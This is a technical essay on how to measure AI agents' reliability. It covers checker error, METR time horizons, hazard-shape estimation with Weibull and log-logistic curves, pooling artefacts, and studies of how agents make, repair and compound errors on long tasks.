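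Most failure counts end when a checker accepts an answer, and an imperfect checker sometimes accepts a wrong one. Let ε be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and suppose for simplicity that it accepts every correct one. An attempt then ends the count with probability p + (1 − p)ε, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

The table shows the effect of a checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers.

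| True chance of success | True mean failure count | Measured mean | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.96 | 2% |
| 2% | 49 | 24 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47 | 95% |
| 0 | infinite | 49 | 100% |

A 2% chance of wrongly accepting a failed attempt hardly matters on easy tasks, but it makes an impossible task look like one the agent solves after 49 failures on average. If a checker had at least this chance of error on every task, every agent's failure count would have a finite mean and variance, and the Survival Game would place every agent at the Autonomous Level.

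Human checks support the pattern that answers accepted after more attempts are more often wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to re-judge a sample of maths answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts rejected 28% where the first accepted answer had taken two attempts, 35% where it had taken three or four, and 49% where it had taken five to eight. Two language models that judged the answers found far fewer errors, at most 24% in the five-to-eight group, so a second automatic check may miss many of the errors.

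*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) checked programs with the ordinary tests of the HumanEval programming benchmark, then used a much larger set of tests to judge whether they were correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however many attempts they made. When a wrong program did at least as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute used. These models are now old, and most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so the effect may differ in size on current benchmarks.

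Asking an unreliable checker several times and taking the majority verdict may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works through two cases in which 40% of answers are correct. Majority voting raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 46% to 53% in one case but lowers it from 56% to 50% in the other. Voting removes random errors, but if a checker accepts a particular wrong answer more than half the time, the majority of enough votes will accept it nearly every time.

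Limited human checking is therefore best used on answers that came after many failures. In the ten-task example, suppose an expert finds that the answer accepted after six failures is wrong. The agent has now failed seven times on that task and never succeeded. The estimated unsolved share doubles to 27%, and the capped mean rises from 2.8 to 3.1.

### When attempts cost different amounts

Setting the same spending limit for every task can break the condition on abandoned tasks. Suppose each attempt costs $1 on easy tasks and $5 on hard ones, and the limit is $10 per task. The evaluator gives up on hard tasks after two attempts, while easy tasks get up to ten. From the third attempt onwards, the Kaplan–Meier estimate gets new data only from easy tasks, so it overstates the agent's ability.

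An evaluator with $10 to spend on each task can measure survival time in dollars instead of attempts. Every task then has the same limit, and the evaluator can report the share of tasks still unsolved after spending $1, $5 or $10 on each. Plotting this share against spending also allows a fair comparison between a cheap agent that fails often and an expensive one that fails rarely.

An evaluator can also save money by stopping the whole test once the result is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes Bayesian rules for this and warns that they may fail if the choice of test items depends on earlier results or if the model's behaviour drifts during the test. Drift is a particular risk with failure counts because the hardest tasks take the longest to finish, and a company may update its model while they are still running.

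## Does an agent's risk of failure change as a task goes on?

Anyone who leaves an agent to work alone for hours would like to know when it is most likely to fail. If the hazard falls during the task, an agent that has got through its first hour deserves more trust in the second. If the hazard rises, it makes sense to check more often towards the end or break the task up. Most of the argument over this question concerns data that METR collected for another purpose.

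### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing, and its 80% horizon is the length it has an 80% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, not of how long an agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

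The human time for a task is normally the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give about four human attempts per task as typical, and report that METR fell back on an expert's figure for 29% of tasks. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time t, which Zhao writes as

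$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. The 50% horizon is h, and a larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

Horizons have grown quickly. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at about four minutes, and METR gives GPT-5 about two hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 as of March 2026. The estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving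 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest results, published on November 20, 2026. The survival analyses below use METR's two earlier data releases, with 170 and 228 tasks.

### Ord's half-life

In May 2025, Ord read METR's curve as a survival curve with human minutes as the clock. In the simplest version the hazard is the same in every minute, so

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

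If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

METR first estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. The second length is about a quarter of the first, while a constant hazard predicts about a third, a difference Ord considered within the noise. He drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one parameter fewer, but he ran no formal comparison. The people METR timed did not fit a constant hazard. They succeeded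 about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

### The Weibull curve and a change of mind

A formal comparison followed in January 2026, when Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve has one more parameter than an exponential, the shape k:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

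The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). It is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. At k = 0.6, for example, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of the hazard one hour in.

Hamilton found a shape of about 0.37 for people and, in Zhao's summary, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February, Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because every model's shape was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noticed that the shape had hardly changed over the years, while the scale of the curve had improved greatly.

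The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The log-logistic curve has β = 0.97, which makes it as steep as the Weibull curve at ten hours.

| Curve | Success at 5 hours | At 20 hours | At 100 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 71% | 25% | 0.1% | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 65% | 32% | 3.1% | 2.0 hours | 1.4 minutes |
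| Log-logistic, β = 0.97 | 66% | 34% | 9.7% | 2.4 hours | 5.3 minutes |

At twice the 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts 25% success, while a Weibull curve with shape 0.7, which has a falling hazard, predicts 32%. An evaluator would need about 150 tasks of that length for this seven-point gap to equal two standard errors. A single agent's results are therefore weak evidence for either curve, and the case for a falling hazard came from many agents showing the same pattern.

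The two curves with falling hazards are almost impossible to tell apart between 5 and 20 hours, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly four. In the fits that Ord discusses, the factor is 20, although the log-logistic curve fits the data only slightly better. Ord leans towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and could be spoiled by a few broken ones. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on performance elsewhere on the curve. As METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations, a two-parameter fit can't follow the top and bottom of the curve separately, so an agent that gets better at very long tasks may get a lower 80% horizon.

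### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

Ord's new conclusion may be wrong for a reason he gave in a footnote to his 2025 essay. METR's tasks may differ in their risk of failure per minute, and pooling them can make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't fall on any individual task.

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. Its chance of getting through each hour without failing is always 90% on an easy task and 30% on a hard one.

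| | Easy tasks still going | Hard tasks still going | Pooled survival in that hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| After 1 hour | 900 | 300 | 60% |
| After 2 hours | 810 | 90 | 75% |
| After 3 hours | 729 | 27 | 84% |

The pooled survival rate climbs from 60% to 84% because the hard tasks fail early, and by the third hour nine in ten of the remaining tasks are easy. The same kind of frailty explains why Agent B's chance of success fell on repeated attempts, except that there the easy tasks were solved early and the hard ones remained.

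A Weibull curve fitted to these figures has a shape parameter of about 0.6, the value Ord gives for AI agents. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

METR's data make the problem worse, because each task has only one length and nobody followed an agent from the first hour of a task into the second. In a survival reading, the risk of failure in the "second hour" is estimated by comparing two-hour tasks with different, one-hour tasks.

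GPT-5's results show such a mixture. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every one of those tasks, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of them.

The same doubt applies to the gap between people and machines. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would explain their lower shape parameter. But the human curve pools people of different abilities as well as tasks of different difficulty, whereas each agent has its own curve. That extra mixing would lower the human shape parameter even if people never corrected their mistakes.

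### A curve gives only a lower limit

Zhao worked out exactly how much can be inferred from a fitted curve. In his model, each task's hazard over time is a shared Weibull hazard with shape k, multiplied by a number specific to that task, called its frailty. The spread of frailties is the same for tasks of every length.

If a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 describes the success rates over tasks of different lengths, the shape within each task can be any number from 0.6 upwards. The same holds for METR's curve, with β in place of 0.6. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can hide a rise in the hazard, because the riskiest tasks keep dropping out, but it can't make a falling hazard look constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

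The shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 are compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. More tasks or better curve fitting won't show which is right, since all three can produce exactly the same curve.

If an agent's 80% horizon in METR's published numbers is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, β is below 1 and all three possibilities remain open. If it is more than a quarter, β is above 1, and within Zhao's model only a rising hazard can explain the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost exactly on the border, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

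### What a second attempt adds

Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the three cases because they show how much tasks differ. In the mixed example, the probability that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if the task is easy and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% if it is hard. The average is 45%, which is also the agent's success rate on two-hour tasks.

When the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a two-hour task as it is to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, so the agent would be more likely to complete the two-hour task than to succeed in both one-hour attempts. If the hazard rose, the agent would be less likely to do so.

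Zhao's general formula for two attempts at tasks of length t is

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = S\bigl(2^{1/k}\,t\bigr)$$

The table applies it to three agents that each succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks, 46% of two-hour tasks and 37% of three-hour tasks. Because their curves are identical, METR's method would give all three the same horizons.

| Hazard within a task | How much tasks of one length differ | Both attempts at a one-hour task succeed | Task length with the same chance on one attempt |
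|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | not at all | 36% | 3.2 hours |
| Constant (k = 1) | a lot | 46% | 2 hours |
| Rises (k = 2) | even more | 53% | 1.4 hours |

The more often two attempts at the same task have the same outcome, the more of the curve's shape must come from differences between tasks, and the higher k has to be. At the extreme, if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, both attempts would succeed 60% of the time.

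If the hazard is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on a single attempt at a task has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four on tasks a quarter as long. In METR's data, the tasks only have to be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6 in Zhao's model.

These inferences depend on attempts at a task being independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, and on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. Zhao's estimates also depend on METR's log-logistic curve being correct. To describe the result as a hazard that changes during a task, he also needs the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps when they are the whole task.

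The second assumption deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but a four-hour task has twice the hourly hazard of a one-hour task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks then succeeds on 43% of four-hour tasks, not the 66% that a common hazard would give. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a Weibull fit would give a shape of 1.5, which would wrongly suggest that the agent's hazard rises during a task, when in fact the longer tasks are harder from the start.

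### METR's data in pairs

METR ran each agent several times per task, so Zhao could pair attempts by the same agent at the same task. For each agent, he fitted the usual curve to the success rates, then shifted it sideways until it matched how often both attempts in a pair succeeded. The size of the shift, measured in doublings of task length, estimates 1/k. A shift of one doubling means a constant hazard, a smaller shift means a rising hazard, and a larger shift means a falling one.

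No agent showed a falling hazard. Across more than 600 heavily overlapping combinations of agent and analysis method, no 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard rather than evidence against one.

The evidence for a rising hazard is mixed. The next table shows how many of the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) had an interval entirely below one doubling.

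| Attempts and tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of attempts | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Attempts can agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR launches several attempts together and an infrastructure fault ruins all of them, their agreement pushes the estimate towards a rising hazard. To guard against this, Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of attempts that started in different batches, as shown in the second row. The estimates still indicated a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release. In the newer release, only five of the ten models had enough such pairs, and the estimates indicated a rising hazard for three of those five.

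The third row weakens the case for a rising hazard the most. METR measured human times for some tasks and estimated them for others. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured times in the newer release, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, which could explain part of this, but the estimates also moved. Across all the models he could analyse, the median distance was 0.66 doublings on the full set, 0.78 on tasks with measured times and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times. Both subsets therefore look closer to a constant hazard than the full set does. That could happen if the two kinds of task have different success curves and their proportions vary with task length, so that pooling them distorts the result. However, the three medians don't cover exactly the same models, and Zhao lists pooling as one of several possible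 explanations.

Errors in the human times might have the opposite effect. If they are random errors around the true time, they increase the distance, and correcting for them would strengthen the case for a rising hazard. A correction based on an outside estimate of the errors' size lowers the median for leading models in the newer release from 0.52 to 0.43 doublings. But if METR's recorded times are smoothed versions of the true ones, as an expert's round-number guesses might be, no correction is needed and this one makes the distance too short.

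The estimates are unstable. GPT-5 appears in both releases, with a distance of 0.27 doublings in the older one and 0.46 in the newer one, which correspond to shapes of 3.7 and 2.2. Both shapes imply that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, but they differ too much for either to be treated as a property of GPT-5.

*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review for the ICLR 2027 conference, independently reaches a similar conclusion, also using METR's repeated attempts. According to Zhao, it estimates the spread of task difficulty without assuming a particular form, and finds shapes above 1 after correcting for that spread. It also acknowledges the problem that longer tasks are harder. If difficulty grows as a power of length, the fitted shape is the true shape plus the exponent, as in the example with four-hour tasks, and data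 of this kind can't separate the two.

Together, the two analyses remove the support for a hazard that falls during a task, but they don't establish that it rises. The measured-time result is too problematic to support that conclusion, and both analyses would show a rising hazard if METR's longer tasks were merely harder per minute than its shorter ones.

### Is human time a good clock?

All these curves assume that difficulty for an AI system grows smoothly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, using the same curve for all the systems. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that half-hour tasks in METR's collection are barely harder for AI than two-minute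 tasks.

This is probably because the half-hour tasks METR happened to collect suit AI systems unusually well. If the pooled curve were a survival curve, agents would run almost no risk of failing between the second minute of a task and the thirtieth, and then start failing again. It is hard to think of a reason why they would. The curve's shape therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the collection, which is a reason to distrust any reading of it as the course of a single attempt.

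Nguyen and Fithian's models also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the best of METR's versions, on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For those systems, going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. For the strongest systems in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight part should continue beyond the longest tasks, which took people about 30 hours, so the new week-long horizons need the same check.

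Alexander Barry examined the choice of curve in a March 2026 research note for METR. According to Nguyen and Fithian, he found that predictions on held-out tasks improved when all AI systems shared a single slope β instead of each having its own. This agrees with Ord's observation that the Weibull shape hardly changes from model to model. On a logarithmic scale, progress seems to shift the whole curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape.

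Jonas Moss, in a LessWrong post of February 2026, focused on differences between tasks of the same length. According to Zhao, Moss's model gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the value expected for its length, and distinguishes two success rates that METR's curve conflates. These are an agent's success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length and its success rate on a task picked at random. The two rates can differ widely, and in Moss's analysis the choice between them changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

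In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent's 80% horizon is about 22 minutes over all tasks, two hours and seven minutes on the easy ones, and 11 minutes on the hard ones. METR's 80% horizon is therefore the right figure only for users who can't tell easy tasks from hard ones in advance. Users who can tell them apart can delegate easy tasks nearly six times longer than the overall horizon, with the same 80% chance of success.

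### Which uses depend on the answer?

The pooled curve is enough to compare agents by their 50% horizons. It is also enough to predict how often an agent will succeed on a new task of a given length, provided that the task comes from the same collection and its length is within the measured range. Neither use requires any assumption about hazards or about what produces the curve.

This dispute also doesn't affect the growth trend. METR (2026) found a doubling time since 2019 of 195.8 days with its older set of tasks and 196.5 days with the newer one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large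 as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The headline horizons therefore depend more on how people are timed than on the theory of hazards.

How far an agent's hazard must fall to lengthen its horizon depends on how the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard has shape k, dividing it by some factor at all times multiplies the horizon by that factor raised to the power 1/k. The two factors are equal only if the hazard is constant (k = 1), although Ord writes in the web version of his 2025 essay that they are equal for any survival curve. To double its horizon, an agent has to cut its hazard to about 66% of the old value if k = 0.6, to 50% if k = 1, and to 25% if k = 2. The same trend in horizons can therefore reflect modest or very large improvements in reliability per minute of human work, and METR's data don't show which.

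Forecasts of high reliability depend on the part of the curve where failures are rare. Ord estimated in 2025 that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap would be 22 months under a constant hazard and 31 months under a Weibull curve with shape 0.7. Deciding between these figures would require a large number of short, carefully checked tasks, rather than repeated attempts at long ones. Even then, the forecast assumes that the curve keeps its form as agents improve.

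The cause of the pooled curve matters most when someone wants to change how an agent works. Suppose the pooled survival rates are 60% in the first hour and 75% in the second, and a person has confirmed that the work is sound after one hour. If the agent carries on as before, it has a 75% chance of getting through the second hour, whether its own hazard has fallen or the hard tasks have dropped out.

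Suppose the person hands the sound, half-finished work to a fresh copy of the agent. If all tasks were alike and the hazard had fallen because the agent had learned about the problem, the fresh copy's chance of success would drop back to about 60%. If the tasks differ and each has a constant hazard, the fresh copy would do as well as the original, at 75%. If the hazard rises during a task, perhaps because the agent's record of its own work becomes long and cluttered, the fresh copy would do better than the original. A developer choosing between one long session and several short ones needs to know which of these is true, and can't learn it from a time horizon.

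## What happens when errors are counted inside a task?

METR grades each attempt only at the end, so a time horizon can't distinguish an agent that avoids mistakes from one that makes many and repairs them. The two agents can have the same success rate at every task length.

### Making errors and surviving them

Agent E makes an error on 10% of its steps and repairs 90% of its errors. Agent F makes an error on 1% of its steps and repairs none. Suppose that all steps are alike and that an unrepaired error always loses the task. If e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the chance that the agent repairs it, the chance of finishing a task of n steps is

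$$S(n) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

E and F each have a 1% chance of failing the task at each step, so both complete 100 steps about 37% of the time. But the average number of errors an agent recovers from before the fatal one is r/(1 − r), which is nine for E and zero for F.

The average of nine repaired errors per fatal error assumes that E keeps working until it fails, but real tasks end. In 1,000 attempts at a 100-step task, E fails about 634 times. The failed attempts contain an average of only 3.8 repaired errors, because many of them end early. All 1,000 attempts together contain about 5,700 repaired errors, which is again nine for each of the 634 fatal errors.

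The count of errors survived can't rank E and F, because they do equally well on these tasks, but it helps predict how they would do elsewhere. If the steps are irreversible payments, E finishes 100 of them about three times in 100,000, while F still finishes 37% of the time. If instead the environment adds faults, such as pages that fail to load, on another 5% of steps, and each agent repairs these at its usual rate, E finishes 22% of the time and F only 0.2%.

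The two agents also need different supervision. If a supervisor stepped in at every error, nine out of ten interruptions would be unnecessary for E, but none would be for F.

### How often do agents repair their errors?

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded attempts at browser and desktop tasks. In one attempt, the agent clicked on the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field on an airline's website, and then typed "SEA" in the address bar. It noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8.

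The agents repaired 725 of the errors, or 52%, without outside help. The table is calculated from the counts for the three models that worked on the same set of tasks from the OSWorld benchmark.

| Model | Attempts | Errors per attempt | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 66% | 0.35 |
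| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 61% | 0.31 |

Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5, but Kimi made fewer errors and left slightly fewer unrepaired. The difference in unrepaired errors could be noise, so neither model is clearly ahead. Both did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made more errors and repaired a smaller share of them. All three models are now well behind the best models, so their repair rates are weak evidence about current agents.

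Real errors don't fit the assumption that every unrepaired error loses the task. Of the 727 attempts that contained an error, agents completed the task in 60% of those where they repaired every error, 18% where they repaired some, and 21% where they repaired none. Some unrepaired errors must therefore have been harmless. Agents also failed in 40% of the attempts where they repaired every error the annotators found, perhaps because they ran out of steps or the annotators missed an error.

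Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps from error to repair on the OSWorld tasks and three on a separate set of web tasks, although the slowest took 78 steps. An error near the end of an attempt may leave the agent too few steps to repair it. Duan and colleagues count such errors as unrepaired, so their figures may understate what agents could do with a higher step limit.

Quick repairs suggest that many of these errors were easy to see. Agents do much worse when they get no sign that something is wrong. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for AI agents, every agent that began to starve eventually found food, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. The same agents had trouble preparing for later stages of a task without an error message to prompt them.

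*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, CUA-Recovery, that starts agents in 2,250 desktop states where something has already gone wrong. Agents recognised the error at most 44% of the time. An agent that noticed 44% of its errors and could repair only those would survive an average of at most 0.8 errors before a fatal one, however good it was at fixing them. Agents could exceed this limit because they sometimes repair an error without any sign of having noticed it. Duan and colleagues found no such sign in 172 of 725 repairs.

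Noticing an error is also not enough if the agent misunderstands its cause. *LEAF* (2026) studies language-model agents that control robots. When the evidence of a failure was visually subtle, the agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. When they accidentally undid a completed step, they restored all the lost progress in only 10% to 32% of attempts. *LEAF* then started new agents after the same failed attempts and gave them different amounts of information. The leading models could make the repair once they knew the hidden cause, so diagnosis was the main obstacle.

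Repair also becomes harder as an agent moves further from its mistake. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied computer-use agents working across several applications and found that unaided recovery fell to zero at the two longest distances between an error and its repair. This was partly because the model could no longer see the relevant part of its history.

A single repair rate averages over all these conditions. An agent that repairs 90% of its typing mistakes and 10% of its misunderstandings can have an overall rate anywhere between 10% and 90%, depending on how many of each the tasks cause.

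### Do errors cause more errors?

The model of E and F treats errors as independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a language model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, the language model received one or more words, looked up their numbers, and added them to a running total.

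If a model's accuracy p is the same at every step and it never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean a tenfold increase in the length of task a model can finish.

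The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so they did worse than a constant accuracy would predict. All but the smallest were almost perfect at the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without a written chain of reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

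Attempts with many early errors might also have many late ones only because some attempts are harder. To rule this out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The model was less accurate when more of the answers in its history were wrong, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too did worse as the share of wrong answers rose.

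Time to first failure doesn't measure this effect, so an evaluator has to keep recording errors after the first one. Suppose that two agents each have a 1% chance of error per step until their first error. One stays at 1% afterwards, while the other rises to 5%. Over 100 steps, both have a 63% chance of making at least one error, and their average time to first error is the same. But the first agent makes one error on average and the second makes 2.5.

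When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, the effect disappeared. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards success may make a model less inclined to continue the pattern of earlier answers, or that the model may work on each turn separately because its earlier reasoning is no longer in its context. Asking models to check their previous answers was less effective, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

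Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, while several large models answering without reasoning failed beyond about six. GPT-5 is now more than a year old. Sinha and colleagues present self-conditioning as a property of the models they tested, which better training might remove.

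The experiment left the inserted errors uncorrected, so it doesn't show whether a repaired error has the same effect. That matters for an agent like E, whose history would be full of repaired errors. Duan and colleagues found some evidence that repairs may help. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same type in the same attempt, compared with 48% of later errors of other types.

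Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. However, the comparison includes only cases where the first repair succeeded, so types of error that are easy to repair are overrepresented. An agent that always has a 90% chance of fixing a misplaced click and a 20% chance of fixing a wrong assumption would show the same pattern without learning anything. Inserting errors into the history with and without a repair, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong answers, would distinguish between the two explanations.

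### The same steps in a longer task

Any reading of time horizons as a changing hazard relies on the prefix assumption. Zhao tested this assumption by keeping the first steps of a task fixed and varying its length.

The model received a starting number and two lists, and had to calculate a chain of values:

$$x_k = a_k\,x_{k-1} + b_k$$

At each step, the model multiplied the previous value by the next number in one list and added the next number in the other. Zhao built the chains so that every value stayed between 0 and 9. Each 24-step task was the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model with downloadable weights, attempted each of 100 chains eight times at both lengths.

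The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps. Of the 100 chains, it did better on the short version of 65, better on the long version of 17, and equally well on both versions of 18. If length made no difference, the model would be equally likely to do better on either version of a chain, and a split as uneven as 65 to 17 would almost never occur.

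Zhao ran three more experiments on new chains, one of them with two sets of model settings. He wrote down the design and main analysis of all four in advance but did not file the plans with an outside registry. The table shows how much the share of attempts with correct shared steps fell.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Fall, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
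| Repeat with the pilot's settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Repeat with the recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Separation of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In a longer task, the prompt contains longer lists and the model has to produce more values. To separate these effects, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more values had little effect. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 points of the 31.5-point fall in accuracy, and asking for more values accounted for another 11.4. Zhao's program could not read some of gpt-oss-20b's answers at length 96, and these counted as failures, but accuracy still falls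 by 27 points when unreadable answers are left out.

The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), far below the length at which models usually start losing track of their input. They also led Qwen3-8B to write 42% more. The model may have had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, or it may have made mistakes because it reasoned for longer. Zhao's data don't distinguish between these explanations.

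The result shows how a hazard estimated from finished tasks can be wrong. Only 72% of attempts at the 48-step task reach the second half without an error. Suppose that half of those also complete the second half without an error, so that 36% of all attempts get every step right. An analyst who sees only final results would compare this 36% with the 87% success rate on 24-step tasks and conclude that 41% of attempts survive the second half. That estimate is too low because it counts some first-half failures as second-half failures.

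Zhao found this distortion in his own data. With the pilot's settings, a method that used only final results gave a hazard shape of 5.2 in the repeat experiment, while the same method applied to steps within the 48-step attempts gave 3.6. Both values mean that the hazard rises during the task, but using only final results made the rise look steeper than it was.

The rise also appears among attempts of the same length. In the pilot's 48-step attempts, the share with every step right was 50 percentage points lower than expected from the first 24 steps if the hazard were constant. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 13 points lower. At least some of the chains therefore became riskier in their second half.

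More data on finished tasks would not normally expose a failure of the prefix assumption. As long as longer tasks have lower success rates, evaluators can fit a single survival curve to the results and treat each task as the beginning of the next longer one. Zhao proves that this is possible even if the early steps of long tasks are much harder than those of short tasks. If the tasks have comparable beginnings, evaluators can test the assumption by recording whether each attempt is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

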